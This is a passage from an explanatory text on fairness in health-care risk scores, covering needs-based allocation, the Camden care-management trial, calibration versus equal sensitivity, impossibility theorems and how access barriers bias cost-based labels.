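Treatments work only with some probability, their benefits may arrive years later, and patients often do best on several at once. According to Herlitz, work by Hope, Østerdal and Hasman shows that simple notions of need can't easily account for these facts. In *An inquiry into the principles of needs-based allocation of health care*, Hope, Østerdal and Hasman add that a usable principle must also specify how to weigh the degree of need against the cost of meeting it. Juth (2015), in *Challenges for Principles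 of Need in Health Care*, suggests that needs give people a claim to a minimally acceptable life or level of health and nothing more, so someone has to decide how much health is enough.

### Equal care for equal need, more care for more

Two principles connect need to fairness under any definition of need. Horizontal equity requires equal care for people with equal need. Vertical equity requires more care for people with more need, and in its strict form, the difference in care should be proportional to the difference in need.

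In the population of 2,000, demographic parity violated horizontal equity, because people in need had twice the chance of a place in group A as in group B. Dividing the places in proportion to need satisfied it. Vertical equity was not at issue, since each person was either in need or not. Real needs vary in degree, but a programme usually offers each patient either a place or nothing, so it can at most admit the neediest first, unless its nurses also spend more time with some patients than with others. Funding decisions allow finer gradations. By 2019, according to Barra and colleagues, the Swedish system for subsidising medicines was accepting costs of about 1,000,000 kronor per QALY for the most severe conditions, 750,000 for severe ones and 500,000 for moderate ones.

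Research on algorithms has concentrated on treating like people alike. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, note that the field has many formal definitions of that idea but has barely explored how to account for relevant differences between people. In health economics both principles are routine. Núñez and Chi (2013), in *Equity in health care utilization in Chile*, tested horizontal equity with a national survey from 2006. They used age, sex and reported health problems to estimate how much care each person needed, and compared this with the care people actually used, along the whole range of incomes. Their index of inequity is

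horizontal inequity = C (care used) − C (care needed)

where C, a concentration index, is zero if care is spread evenly from poor to rich and positive if richer people have more than an even share. Subtracting the index for needed care allows for the fact that poorer people are often sicker. Núñez and Chi found inequity in favour of the better-off.

Their method estimates "needed" care from the average amount that people with the same characteristics use, a weakness that also matters for risk scores. If everyone with depression gets too little treatment, the estimate of what they need will be too low. The method can detect that poor people with depression get less care than rich people with depression, but not that both get too little.

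Equal care for equal need doesn't guarantee equal health. Culyer gives the example of Charlie and Dawn, who are equally ill and would need the same amount of care to gain all they could from it. That care would restore Dawn to full health but improve Charlie's only modestly. If the budget covers only half of their combined need, horizontal equity requires an even split, and Dawn ends up healthier than Charlie. Culyer thinks the real aim is a more equal distribution of health, and that allocating care in proportion to need is a poor guide to it. Earlier, in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care* (1992), Culyer and Wagstaff found anomalies in allocating care by need, by initial health and by capacity to benefit. Few care management programmes could aim for equal health, since so much of health depends on other things. But the objection shows that a score could track need perfectly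 and still leave the worst-off patients as far behind as before.

Culyer also separates access to assessment from access to treatment. Nobody knows who can benefit until someone has examined them, so everyone who might benefit should have equal access to an assessment. Access to treatment should then be unequal, because it should depend on what the assessment found. A risk score is often used before any clinician has looked at the patient's case, so it rations the assessment as well as the care. A patient whose score is wrongly low can therefore be denied the examination that would have revealed the error.

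### Which differences count as disparities

Unequal care for two groups isn't unfair if it reflects unequal need. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, built this into its definition of a health care disparity. As Choi (2024) reports in *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities*, a disparity is the gap in quality of care between minority patients and others that remains after accounting for differences in how ill they are, what care they clinically need and which treatments they want.

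In practice, researchers often implement the definition by adjusting for health but not for income, education or region. Choi illustrates this with 5,380 intensive care patients, some of whom received a right heart catheter, a tube that doctors pass into the heart to measure pressures. The rate of catheter use was 1.86 percentage points lower for Black patients than for white patients. White patients tended to have lower blood pressure, which is a clinical reason to use the catheter, so part of the gap could be legitimate and the analysis should remove that part. Black patients were also less likely to have private insurance. If that explains some of the gap, that part is still a disparity, and adjusting for insurance would wrongly remove it from the results. Choi acknowledges that there are other ways to apply the definition.

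Under conditional demographic parity, health status is then a legitimate reason for unequal selection rates, but income is not. An evaluator who matched rich and poor patients on income before comparing them would remove the differences that the comparison should find.

Treatment preferences are harder to handle. One patient may decline a care manager because she would rather look after herself, and respecting that preference wrongs nobody. Another may decline because a hospital once treated her badly. The two refusals look the same in the records, but distrust is an access barrier, and counting it as a preference would excuse the health system for a problem it helped to cause.

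### Cost, need and benefit as targets of prediction

The outcome a developer chooses to predict can change who is selected, even when the data and the goal seem fixed. Black and colleagues found an example outside medicine, in models that select American taxpayers for audit. When the models predicted whether a person had understated their tax by more than $200, audits were concentrated on people with low and middle incomes. Predicting the amount of the understatement instead shifted audits substantially towards people with high incomes and recovered more money.

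The main targets a health system might predict are cost, need and benefit. Cost is the right target for setting budgets and insurer payments such as capitation. But a payment formula fitted to past spending will allot too little for patients who have had trouble getting care, so the money will not cover proper treatment if they start coming in.

Need is the basis of a patient's claim to care. Culyer defines it as the spending that would exhaust a person's capacity to benefit, so need and cost are in the same unit. They are equal when people receive all the cost-effective care that could help them and nothing else, which is probably the best defence of using cost as a label. The label is wrong when patients miss care that would help them or receive care that doesn't. If the diabetes patient in the table never gets to a clinic, he needs $9,000 of care but has a recorded cost of zero. If doctors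 spend $60,000 on scans and hospital stays that do nothing for the patient with brain disease, she has the highest cost of the four patients but, on this definition, no need for any of that care.

Benefit is what the programme changes:

benefit = expected health with the programme − expected health without it

Benefit is how much a particular programme would change what happens to a patient. It resembles capacity to benefit, which concerns the best care available rather than one programme. No dataset contains an individual's benefit, because each patient either enters the programme or doesn't. Researchers can estimate the average benefit by assigning places at random and, if the trial is large enough, how it varies between kinds of patients. A model trained on ordinary records of cost, admissions or illness predicts what will happen to patients, but not how much a programme would change it.

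### The Camden trial

The best-known test of whether heavy hospital users benefit from extra care took place in Camden, New Jersey, a poor city where a local non-profit, the Camden Coalition, ran a celebrated programme. The Coalition looked for hospital patients with at least one other admission in the past six months, at least two chronic conditions, and further difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or a long list of medicines. Fewer than 1% of the city's residents qualified, but they accounted for 11% of its hospital spending. For about three months after discharge, nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits.

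*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of patients in the programme had returned to hospital, compared with 61.7% of those in usual care. After adjustment, the difference was 0.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61). The trial therefore makes a reduction of more than about six points unlikely but can't exclude a smaller one.

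A study without a control group would have wrongly concluded that the programme reduced hospital admissions. The share of the programme's patients admitted to hospital fell by 38 percentage points from the six months before enrolment to the six months after, but it fell by a similar amount in the control group. People enter such programmes when their hospital use is at its peak, and many would have improved anyway. Culyer avoids this mistake by insisting on comparing health with and without care, instead of before and after it.

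The Coalition chose patients by their past admissions and social difficulties, not their predicted cost, so the trial doesn't test scores that predict cost. But it is strong evidence against a common reason for using those scores, the inference that expensive patients must be the ones extra care will help.

### Replies to the trial

Some researchers and practitioners suggested that the Coalition had carried out a good idea imperfectly. It had aimed for a home visit within five days of discharge and a medical appointment within seven, but achieved both for only 28% of patients. *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation using the insurance records of 561 participants. The programme had raised the share who saw a doctor or nurse at an outpatient office within 14 days from 27% to 42%,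 about as much as similar programmes had elsewhere. Visits to emergency departments didn't fall. The programme got more patients to appointments, but the appointments didn't keep them out of hospital. The Coalition's founder, Jeffrey Brenner, had drawn a similar conclusion when the trial came out. He told the *New York Times* that his patients lacked housing and other support, and that "We're coordinating to nowhere, essentially."

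Kangovi and Grande (2020), in *Don't Throw Cold Water On Health Care's Hot Spotters*, object that one disappointing trial doesn't discredit the approach. They cite a Chicago programme that found housing for homeless patients and cut hospital admissions by 29%, and three Philadelphia trials in which support from community health workers reduced total days in hospital by two-thirds. The Philadelphia programme was their own, and Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues point out that it did not reduce readmissions in any of its three evaluations. Both descriptions may be accurate, since patients can return to hospital as often but stay for less time. Kangovi and Grande also note that the Camden trial did not measure other aspects of patients' health or experience of care. This gap is important because the trial shows that the programme did not reduce hospital use, but not whether patients felt better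 or managed their illnesses better.

Another reply is that the programme worked for some patients and that the average hid it. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), who included researchers from the Coalition, examined this in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. They modelled which programme patients had engaged, using only facts recorded before randomisation, and used the model to identify similar people in both arms of the trial. Among the 20% of participants most likely to engage, 19.0% of those in the programme returned to hospital within 30 days, against 31.2% of the controls. At 180 days, the trial's original measure, the figures were 53.2% and 66.2%, but with only 156 people the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues also examined several time spans, outcomes and subgroups, which makes it more likely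 that some differences arose by chance, so their result is more a reason for another trial than a finding to act on.

If the pattern is real, it is another reason against selecting people by past use. The patients most likely to engage were about as ill as participants overall but had used hospitals less. They averaged 2.0 admissions in the previous six months, compared with 2.7 for all participants, and 57% described their health as poor, compared with 54% overall. A list ordered by past admissions would have placed many of them below people whom the programme helped less.

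Selecting people by expected benefit could exclude some of those in greatest need. According to the Camden Coalition's *Randomized controlled trial*, patients with unstable housing, recent contact with the criminal justice system or behavioural health needs were among the least likely to engage. A score that predicted benefit from this programme would tend to rank them low, although many were in desperate circumstances. The Coalition responded by putting more effort into connecting people with housing, lawyers and addiction treatment. A homeless man who gains nothing from a nurse's visits may gain a great deal from a flat, so a low predicted benefit can be a reason to change the programme instead of passing over the patient.

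## Calibration to need and equal sensitivity for need

Even after a health system has chosen a definition of need, requiring a score to track need can mean two different things. Calibration to need requires that people with the same score be equally needy on average, whatever their group. Equal sensitivity for need requires that the score select the same share of people in need within each group. A score can satisfy one requirement and badly fail the other, even when the records of need are perfect.

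### The two definitions

Let N be a person's need, R the risk score and G the group. A score is calibrated to need if

E[N | R = r, G = A] = E[N | R = r, G = B] for every score r

where E[N | …] is the average need of the people described after the bar. N can be graded, like the number of QALYs that care could restore. It can also be 1 for a person in need and 0 for anyone else, and average need is then the share of people in need. Researchers usually call this criterion sufficiency and apply it to a recorded outcome instead of need. The idea is that the score is sufficient by itself, so that knowing a person's group as well would not improve the estimate of their need.

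Equal average need at each score is a weak requirement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a score that ranks everyone in exactly the wrong order can satisfy it. Many papers, and the examples below, therefore use a stricter version that requires ordinary calibration within every group.

A score has equal sensitivity for need if

P(Ŷ = 1 | N = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | N = 1, G = B)

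where Ŷ is 1 for the people it selects. Hardt and colleagues call this equal opportunity. In lending, for example, it gives everyone who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, whatever their group, and sets no condition for people who would default. Equalised odds is a stronger criterion that also requires equal false positive rates. Separation is stronger still, because it requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in every group.

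With need as the outcome, equal opportunity is close to horizontal equity, since it gives people in need the same chance of care. But it requires a yes-or-no definition of need. If need is measured on a scale, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off, and a score may have equal sensitivity at one cut-off but not at another.

### A calibrated score with unequal sensitivity

Suppose a score can sort the population of 2,000 into only two kinds of people, those with a 5% chance of being in need and those with a 55% chance. Evaluators later learn exactly who was in need and find that the score was calibrated in both groups. For now, the programme has room for everyone with a 55% chance.

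| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 5% | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, in need | 45 | 35 |
| People with a score of 55% (selected) | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, in need | 55 | 165 |
| Sensitivity for need | 55% | 82.5% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 16.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 55% | 55% |

A person in need is far more likely to get a place in the programme if they are in group B than if they are in group A, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of need in both groups and the programme applies the same threshold to everyone. The gap arises because 45 of the 100 people in need in group A have records that look like those of healthy people, compared with 35 of the 200 in group B.

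Going back to 150 places doesn't remove the gap. If a lottery allocates them among the 400 people at 55%, each has a 37.5% chance of getting one. Sensitivity falls to about 21% in group A and 31% in group B, so a person in need is still 1.5 times as likely to get a place in group B as in group A.

### The impossibility results

Two papers showed that such conflicts are unavoidable. Both responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Defenders of the score replied, also correctly, that it was calibrated, so a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

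Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained this with a formula that links the measures of performance in any group. With b for the base rate and PPV for positive predictive value, it is

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

The false positive rate is 1/9 × 0.45/0.55 × 0.55, or 5%, in group A and 1/4 × 0.45/0.55 × 0.825, or 16.9%, in group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't also have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance in sensitivity or false positive rate was inevitable wherever the PPVs were equal.

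The formula has an exception when everyone selected is in need, since PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. The earlier division of 150 places in proportion to need seemed to satisfy everyone because it relied on this exception. The exception does not apply to real scores, which also select some people who are not in need.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

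- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let m₁ be the average score of people in need in a group and m₀ the average score of everyone else. A calibrated score averages b over the whole group, so b = b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀, which rearranges to

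(1 − m₁)/m₀ = (1 − b)/b

The right-hand side is 9 in group A and 4 in group B, but the left-hand side would be the same in both groups if m₁ and m₀ were. The groups therefore cannot have the same m₁ and the same m₀ unless prediction is perfect, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. In the example, m₁ is 0.325 in group A and 0.4625 in group B, while m₀ is 0.075 and 0.134.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. This holds however the scores are produced, even if a committee of doctors estimates each patient's risk. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) showed that equalised odds also conflicts with a weaker criterion than calibration, which only requires average scores to reflect the groups' base rates.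 Some weaker criteria are compatible with equalised odds, including spanning, which Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* and which every calibrated score satisfies.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that a calibrated score cannot also have equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. There is little reason to require both rates to be equal in care management, where a false positive gives someone a nurse they didn't need. That wastes a place but hardly wrongs the person who gets it, whereas a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone in jail. Chouldechova notes that some justice programmes also use risk scores to offer help, and limits the analysis of harm to cases where a high score brings a penalty.

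Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration is compatible with equality for one kind of error, so a score can be both calibrated and equally sensitive across groups. If no better predictions are available for the group with more errors, the best way to achieve this is an unattractive one, making the predictions worse for the other group. Their procedure replaces the scores of randomly chosen people in that group with the group average.

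In the example, the health system could ignore the records of a random third of group B and give each of those people a score of 20%. The scores would still be calibrated, because 20% of those people are in need. Of the 300 people in group B who had a score of 55%, only 200 would keep it, and 110 of them would be in need. Sensitivity would then be 55% in both groups, but 55 people in need in group B would lose their places without any benefit to group A. Pleiss and colleagues expect, surely correctly, that most practitioners would object to such a method in health care.

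A less wasteful approach keeps the scores unchanged and changes how the programme uses them. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a score calibrated in each group is compatible with equal error rates, because error rates also depend on the selection rule, which can differ between groups. With 150 places, the health system could draw 50 people from those with a score of 55% in group A and 100 from those with the same score in group B. On average it would reach 27.5 of the 100 people in need in group A and 55 of the 200 in group B, a sensitivity of 27.5% in both. The total number reached is the same as in the ordinary lottery. But a person with a score of 55% would have a one in two chance of a place in group A and a one in three chance in group B, a difference that people in group B could fairly ask the health system to justify.

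A perfectly calibrated score can also fail a check that looks only at whether selected patients are equally needy on average across groups. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, emphasise that applying one threshold to a calibrated score generally gives unequal PPVs. The example avoids this only because everyone selected has the same score. If half of those selected in group B had scores of 75% instead, the PPV would be 65% in group B and still 55% in group A.

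### Which criterion can a best-possible model satisfy?

In a 2025 paper on comparing performance across groups, Pfohl and colleagues considered a model that predicts as well as its features allow. It gives each patient a risk score equal to the share of people with the same features who have the outcome. Whether this model meets a given fairness criterion depends on how the data arise. Features can be causes of the outcome, as smoking is of lung disease, or effects of it, such as symptoms and test results. The groups can also differ in several ways. The table shows which criteria the model is guaranteed to satisfy in each case.

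| Structure | What differs between the groups | Sufficiency | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (features cause outcome) | How common the features are | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift (features cause outcome) | How often people with the same features have the outcome | Only if the model uses the group | No |
| Label shift (outcome causes features) | How common the outcome is | Only if the model uses the group | Only if the model does not use the group |
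| Presentation shift (outcome causes features) | How the outcome shows itself in the features | Only if the model uses the group | No |

The best possible model that uses the group as a feature is always calibrated. Separation is guaranteed only under label shift, and only when the model ignores the group.

To illustrate label shift, suppose 100 of 1,000 people in group A are in need, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a blood test is positive for 80% of people in need and 10% of everyone else. In group A, 170 people test positive and 80 of them (47%) are in need. In group B, 240 test positive and 160 (67%) are in need. A model that ignores the group gives every positive result the combined figure of 59%. Its error rates are equal across the groups, but it overstates need in group A and understates it in group B. A model that uses the group gives the correct figures of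 47% and 67%, but people in need no longer have the same distribution of scores in the two groups.

Insurance claims contain both causes and effects of illness, and groups usually differ in several ways at once, so no simple causal structure is likely to fit a care management score exactly. Pfohl and colleagues also considered mixtures of these differences. In these mixtures, the best possible model is guaranteed to satisfy sufficiency only if it uses group membership, and it is not guaranteed to satisfy separation. When they used American census survey data to predict who had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

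Pfohl and colleagues conclude that unequal performance alone does not show that a model is unfair. In every structure they studied, even the best possible model could perform unequally across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of patients. They propose reweighting the whole population to match one group's mix, then comparing performance in that group with performance in the reweighted population. In the original example, 10% of group A have a score of 55%. If the whole population had group A's mix of scores, its sensitivity would also be 55%, so the mix of scores explains the gap completely.

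Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a badly fitted model can pass this comparison. They also assume that the recorded outcome is unbiased, which is doubtful when the label is cost, and that there is no limit on how many people can receive the intervention. When places are limited, a gap in sensitivity can determine which people in need miss out on the intervention, even if the gap doesn't reflect a flaw in the model.

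Effective treatment can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, describe a group whose members receive an effective treatment because of their high scores. Fewer of them then have the bad outcome, so the score seems to have overestimated their risk. To avoid this error, Neher and Wolfson compare scores with an estimate of what would have happened without the treatment. An evaluator who measured need only after patients had spent a year in a care programme would have to make a similar correction.

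### The case for calibration and a single threshold

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* defends estimating risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. On this view, the last person selected from each group should have the same risk. Sensitivity is a poor guide to whether this holds because it also depends on how many people are far above or below the threshold. A group with many obviously ill people will have high sensitivity under almost any sensible threshold.

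*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening to show how requiring equal sensitivity can harm patients. It draws on a national US health survey of about 18,000 adults and an earlier estimate that screening is worthwhile for people whose risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5%. At that threshold, screening would miss 1.7% of white people with diabetes but less than 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes. Equalising the two rates at 0.7% would mean screening white people with a risk above 0.9% and Asian people only above 2.5%. Both groups would be worse off, because some white people would have tests that did them more harm than good and some Asian people would miss tests that would have helped them.

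That argument is strong for screening, where everyone above the threshold can have a test, but weaker for care management. With only 150 places for 300 people in need, almost everyone selected could benefit from a correct decision, and equalising sensitivity means taking places from one group to give them to the other. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* itself lists limited resources among the complications for threshold rules, because policymakers might decide to give some groups priority.

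Equalising sensitivity can still substantially reduce the number of people in need whom the programme reaches. Suppose the programme again has 400 places, and all of them must be filled. To equalise sensitivity, it would have to replace about 85 people in group B who each have a 55% chance of being in need with 85 people in group A who each have a 5% chance. Sensitivity would be 59% in both groups, but the programme would reach about 178 people in need instead of 220. With 150 places, equalising sensitivity did not lower this number, because the people who swapped places all had the same score.

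Most real cases probably lie between these two. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city that had $10,000 to spend on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing. Black residents lived further away on average, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced the gain to 710. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say that no single choice is correct, and many people would accept 20 fewer appearances for the more even split.

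According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that calibration is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group. Lily Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfectly accurate score can be calibrated in all of them. Calibration for a few chosen groups does guarantee less than it seems to, but the same is true of demographic parity and equal sensitivity.

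### The case for equal sensitivity

More seriously, a calibrated score can be nearly useless. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a hypothetical bank that wants to turn away Black applicants and rates everyone by the average default rate in their postcode. The scores could be perfectly calibrated by race, and the bank could still use them to deny loans to nearly all Black applicants, including many who would repay.

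The same thing can happen in health care without any bad intent. Suppose group B's scores are as before, but the records of group A are so thin that the model can't tell its members apart and gives each of them the group's base rate of 10%. Group A's scores are calibrated, but a threshold of 55% selects nobody from the group, so its sensitivity falls to zero. An evaluator who checked only calibration would miss the problem, but comparing the two groups' sensitivity would reveal it.

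Accurate scores can have a similar effect when places are scarce. In the blood test example, a model that uses group membership ranks all 240 people with positive results in group B above all 170 in group A. If it fills 150 places from the top, every place goes to group B. This reaches 100 people in need on average, compared with 88 under a lottery among everyone who tested positive. But a person in need in group A has no chance of a place, even after a positive test, because need is less common in that group.

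Several philosophers discussed in the encyclopedia would consider this unfair. Grant argues that people from disadvantaged groups often find it hard to show that they differ from their group's general pattern. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably worsening them for others. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which concerns models that predict the time until an event, also favours separation over calibration for allocating health resources.

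Lazar and Stone's condition is a sensible way to use the two criteria together. A programme that ranks everyone on one list needs calibration to need, because otherwise it will pass over needier people in one group for less needy people in another. A large gap in sensitivity is a reason to find out why the score misses people, and better information can sometimes close the gap. Suppose a short questionnaire identified 50 people among the 900 low scorers in group A who each had a 55% chance of being in need. With those 50 scored at 55% and the other 850 at about 2%, the scores would remain calibrated, and sensitivity in group A would rise from 55% to 82.5%, the same as in group B. The programme would need 50 more places, but it would not have to take any from group B.

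## How access barriers distort cost and utilisation labels

In the examples so far, someone always identified the people in need. In practice, health systems often have to work from cost records. An illness appears in those records only after several steps, and an access barrier can prevent any of them. Some groups face higher barriers than others.

### From a symptom to a bill

*Health inequalities in cancer care*, a review of research on how British patients reach a diagnosis, reports that delays often start at the first step, when a person has to recognise a symptom as serious. More than a third of adults lack the health literacy to manage their own health well, and the problem is worse in deprived areas and among older people.

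Many people who notice a symptom don't seek help for it. Adam, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between symptoms, sociodemographic factors, and general practice help-seeking*, analysed a survey of 10,904 people aged 50 or over in Scotland and the West Midlands of England who had had at least one of 25 symptoms in the past year. Of those with a breast lump, 88% had contacted their general practitioner about it. The figure was 62% for chest pain, 48% for rectal bleeding and 16% for headache. Smokers were less likely than others to seek help for a persistent cough or shortness of breath, both of which smoking can cause. But people in poor health, or too ill to work, were more likely to make contact about many symptoms. Disadvantage therefore doesn't reduce the use of care at every step, at least in a country where seeing a general practitioner is free. (Only a third of the people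 who received the questionnaire returned it, and those who seldom contact a doctor may also be the least likely to answer a survey about it.)

People who decide to seek care may be unable to pay for it. US estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In a Gallup poll, a third of adults said that they or someone in their household had skipped needed care because of cost (Maese, 2026, *Healthcare Costs Force One in Three Americans to Skip Needed Care*). Half of adults aged 19 to 64 had done so in a survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation (Steinzor, 2026, *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts*). The figure is 28% in a summary of polls by KFF, a health policy organisation (*Americans' Challenges with Health Care Costs*, 2026), and 6.0% for 2025 in a large government survey (CDC, 2026, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*). The estimates differ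 partly because Gallup asked about whole households and KFF included care that people had only postponed.

For a cost label, differences in access between groups matter more than the overall level of access. In KFF's polling, 62% of uninsured adults under 65 had skipped or postponed care because of cost, about twice the share among insured adults. In 2025, 21.9% of Hispanic adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured, compared with 11.3% of Black adults, 8.5% of white adults and 4.9% of Asian adults (CDC's *U.S. Uninsured Rate Unchanged in 2025* (2026)). *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) reports the most recent official figure for all adults of that age, 12.6% uninsured from February to June 2026.

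Patients who reach a doctor may still not get the tests that would reveal their illness. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and white emergency patients at two US hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, staff took blood cultures, which detect serious infections, in 10.3% of visits by white patients and 9.5% of visits by Black patients. They measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, less often in visits by white patients (17.2%) than in visits by Black patients (19.3%). Many developers label untested patients as if their results had been normal, so even a small gap in testing becomes a gap in recorded illness. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that Black patients sent home from emergency departments were less likely than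 white patients to have had the tests that go with their diagnosis, but it found no such gap among inpatients.

Together, these barriers lead to missed diagnoses. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reports that an estimated 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

A diagnosis produces further costs only if treatment follows, and an unfilled prescription leaves no pharmacy claim. In KFF's polling, 27% of adults had left a prescription unfilled in the past year because of cost, and 31% had taken an over-the-counter drug instead of a prescribed one. The share who had not taken medicine as prescribed, including those who had skipped doses or cut pills in half, was 52% among adults with household incomes under $40,000 and about 30% among those with incomes of $90,000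 or more.

The last step is billing. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to machine learning in health care, notes that providers may charge patients different amounts for the same service depending on their insurance. A label that counts visits instead of dollars avoids this problem but keeps all the earlier ones. Billing can also affect labels based on diagnosis codes, which exist mainly for billing and can misclassify patients (*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020)).

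### Equal scores for unequal need

A simple model shows what these barriers do to a risk score. Let N be a person's need, measured as Culyer proposes by the spending it would take to meet it. Let C be the person's recorded cost, and let α be the share of need that becomes recorded cost:

C = α·N

The value of α is the product of the shares that get through each step. If 90% of need gets through each of the six steps in group A and 80% in group B, α is 0.53 in group A and 0.26 in group B. A gap of ten percentage points would look unremarkable in a study of any single step, but over six steps it halves the recorded cost of group B. (The survey figures above can't be inserted into this product, because they give the share of people who missed some care and not the share of need that went unmet.)

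Suppose α is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and a model predicts cost as accurately as its features allow. If the features X include a person's group G, or reveal it indirectly, the score is

R = E[C | X, G] = α × E[N | X, G]

with the value of α for that group. Dividing by α gives the average need of the people with a particular score r:

E[N | R = r, G] = r/α

A score of $8,000 therefore corresponds to $10,000 of need in group A and $20,000 in group B. At every score, need in group B is higher by a factor of α in group A divided by α in group B, which is 2 here. A programme that admits everyone with a score above $8,000 therefore requires members of group B to be twice as needy as members of group A. The model predicts cost correctly in both groups, but its scores are not calibrated to need because cost was the wrong target.

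*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the same problem in programmes that use past costs to predict future ones, since patients with similar past needs but different access to care will probably have different past costs. Obermeyer and colleagues measured such a gap in spending between Black and white patients in their 2019 study of a cost-predicting algorithm.

A patient's score depends on the recorded costs of earlier patients who resembled her, so the distortion can also affect people who face no access barriers. A woman in group B with good insurance and a clinic next door will get a low score if the model groups her with people who had neither.

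A single α for each group is a simplification. Almost everyone who breaks a hip ends up in hospital, whatever their insurance, whereas many people with depression never see a doctor about it. In group B, α might be close to 1 for hip fractures and far below 0.4 for depression. A cost score would then disadvantage group B as a whole and, within the group, favour people whose conditions are hard to leave untreated.

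### Random and systematic error

No cost label is exactly right for an individual, because one patient has an expensive accident and another happens to miss an appointment. Such errors make a model harder to train, but they don't favour anyone if they average out to zero among people with the same features. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that when a proxy label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, giving the model more information will in general improve its predictions of the true outcome.

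An error can also be systematic and still leave the ranking of patients unchanged. If access barriers reduced every patient's costs by 40%, the neediest patients would still have the highest scores, and a care programme with 150 places would still select the 150 neediest.

The ranking goes wrong when α varies with something the model can detect, such as postcode, insurance or past visits. More data won't remove this error. A model trained on ten million patients will estimate group B's recorded costs more precisely than one trained on ten thousand, but the ratio of need to score will still differ between the groups.

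### The label route and the feature route

Access barriers can distort a score through its features as well as its label. The two distortions have different consequences, but they are easy to confuse because many models use last year's spending to predict next year's.

The diabetes figures can illustrate both. If 100 of 1,000 insured adults and 100 of 1,000 uninsured adults have diabetes, records would show a diagnosis for 84 of the insured diabetics and 71 of the uninsured diabetics.

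Access barriers can distort a risk score through its features even when the label is correct. Suppose a developer has given everyone a blood test for diabetes, so the label is correct, but the model's only feature is whether a person's record contains a diabetes diagnosis. Of the 916 insured people with no diagnosis, 16 have the disease (1.7%). Of the 929 uninsured people with no diagnosis, 29 have it (3.1%). The model gives all of them the combined figure of 2.4%, which is too low for the uninsured. If the developer adds insurance status as a feature, the model can give each group its correct figure, because the blood tests show that the absence of a diagnosis is weaker evidence that an uninsured person doesn't have diabetes.

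To see how access barriers distort the label, suppose the developer has no blood tests and trains the model to predict a recorded diagnosis of diabetes. If insurance status is a feature, the model will estimate the risk of diabetes at 8.4% for an insured person and 7.1% for an uninsured one, although the true risk is 10% for both. Including information about access makes the score unfair in this case, even though it corrected the score when the label was accurate.

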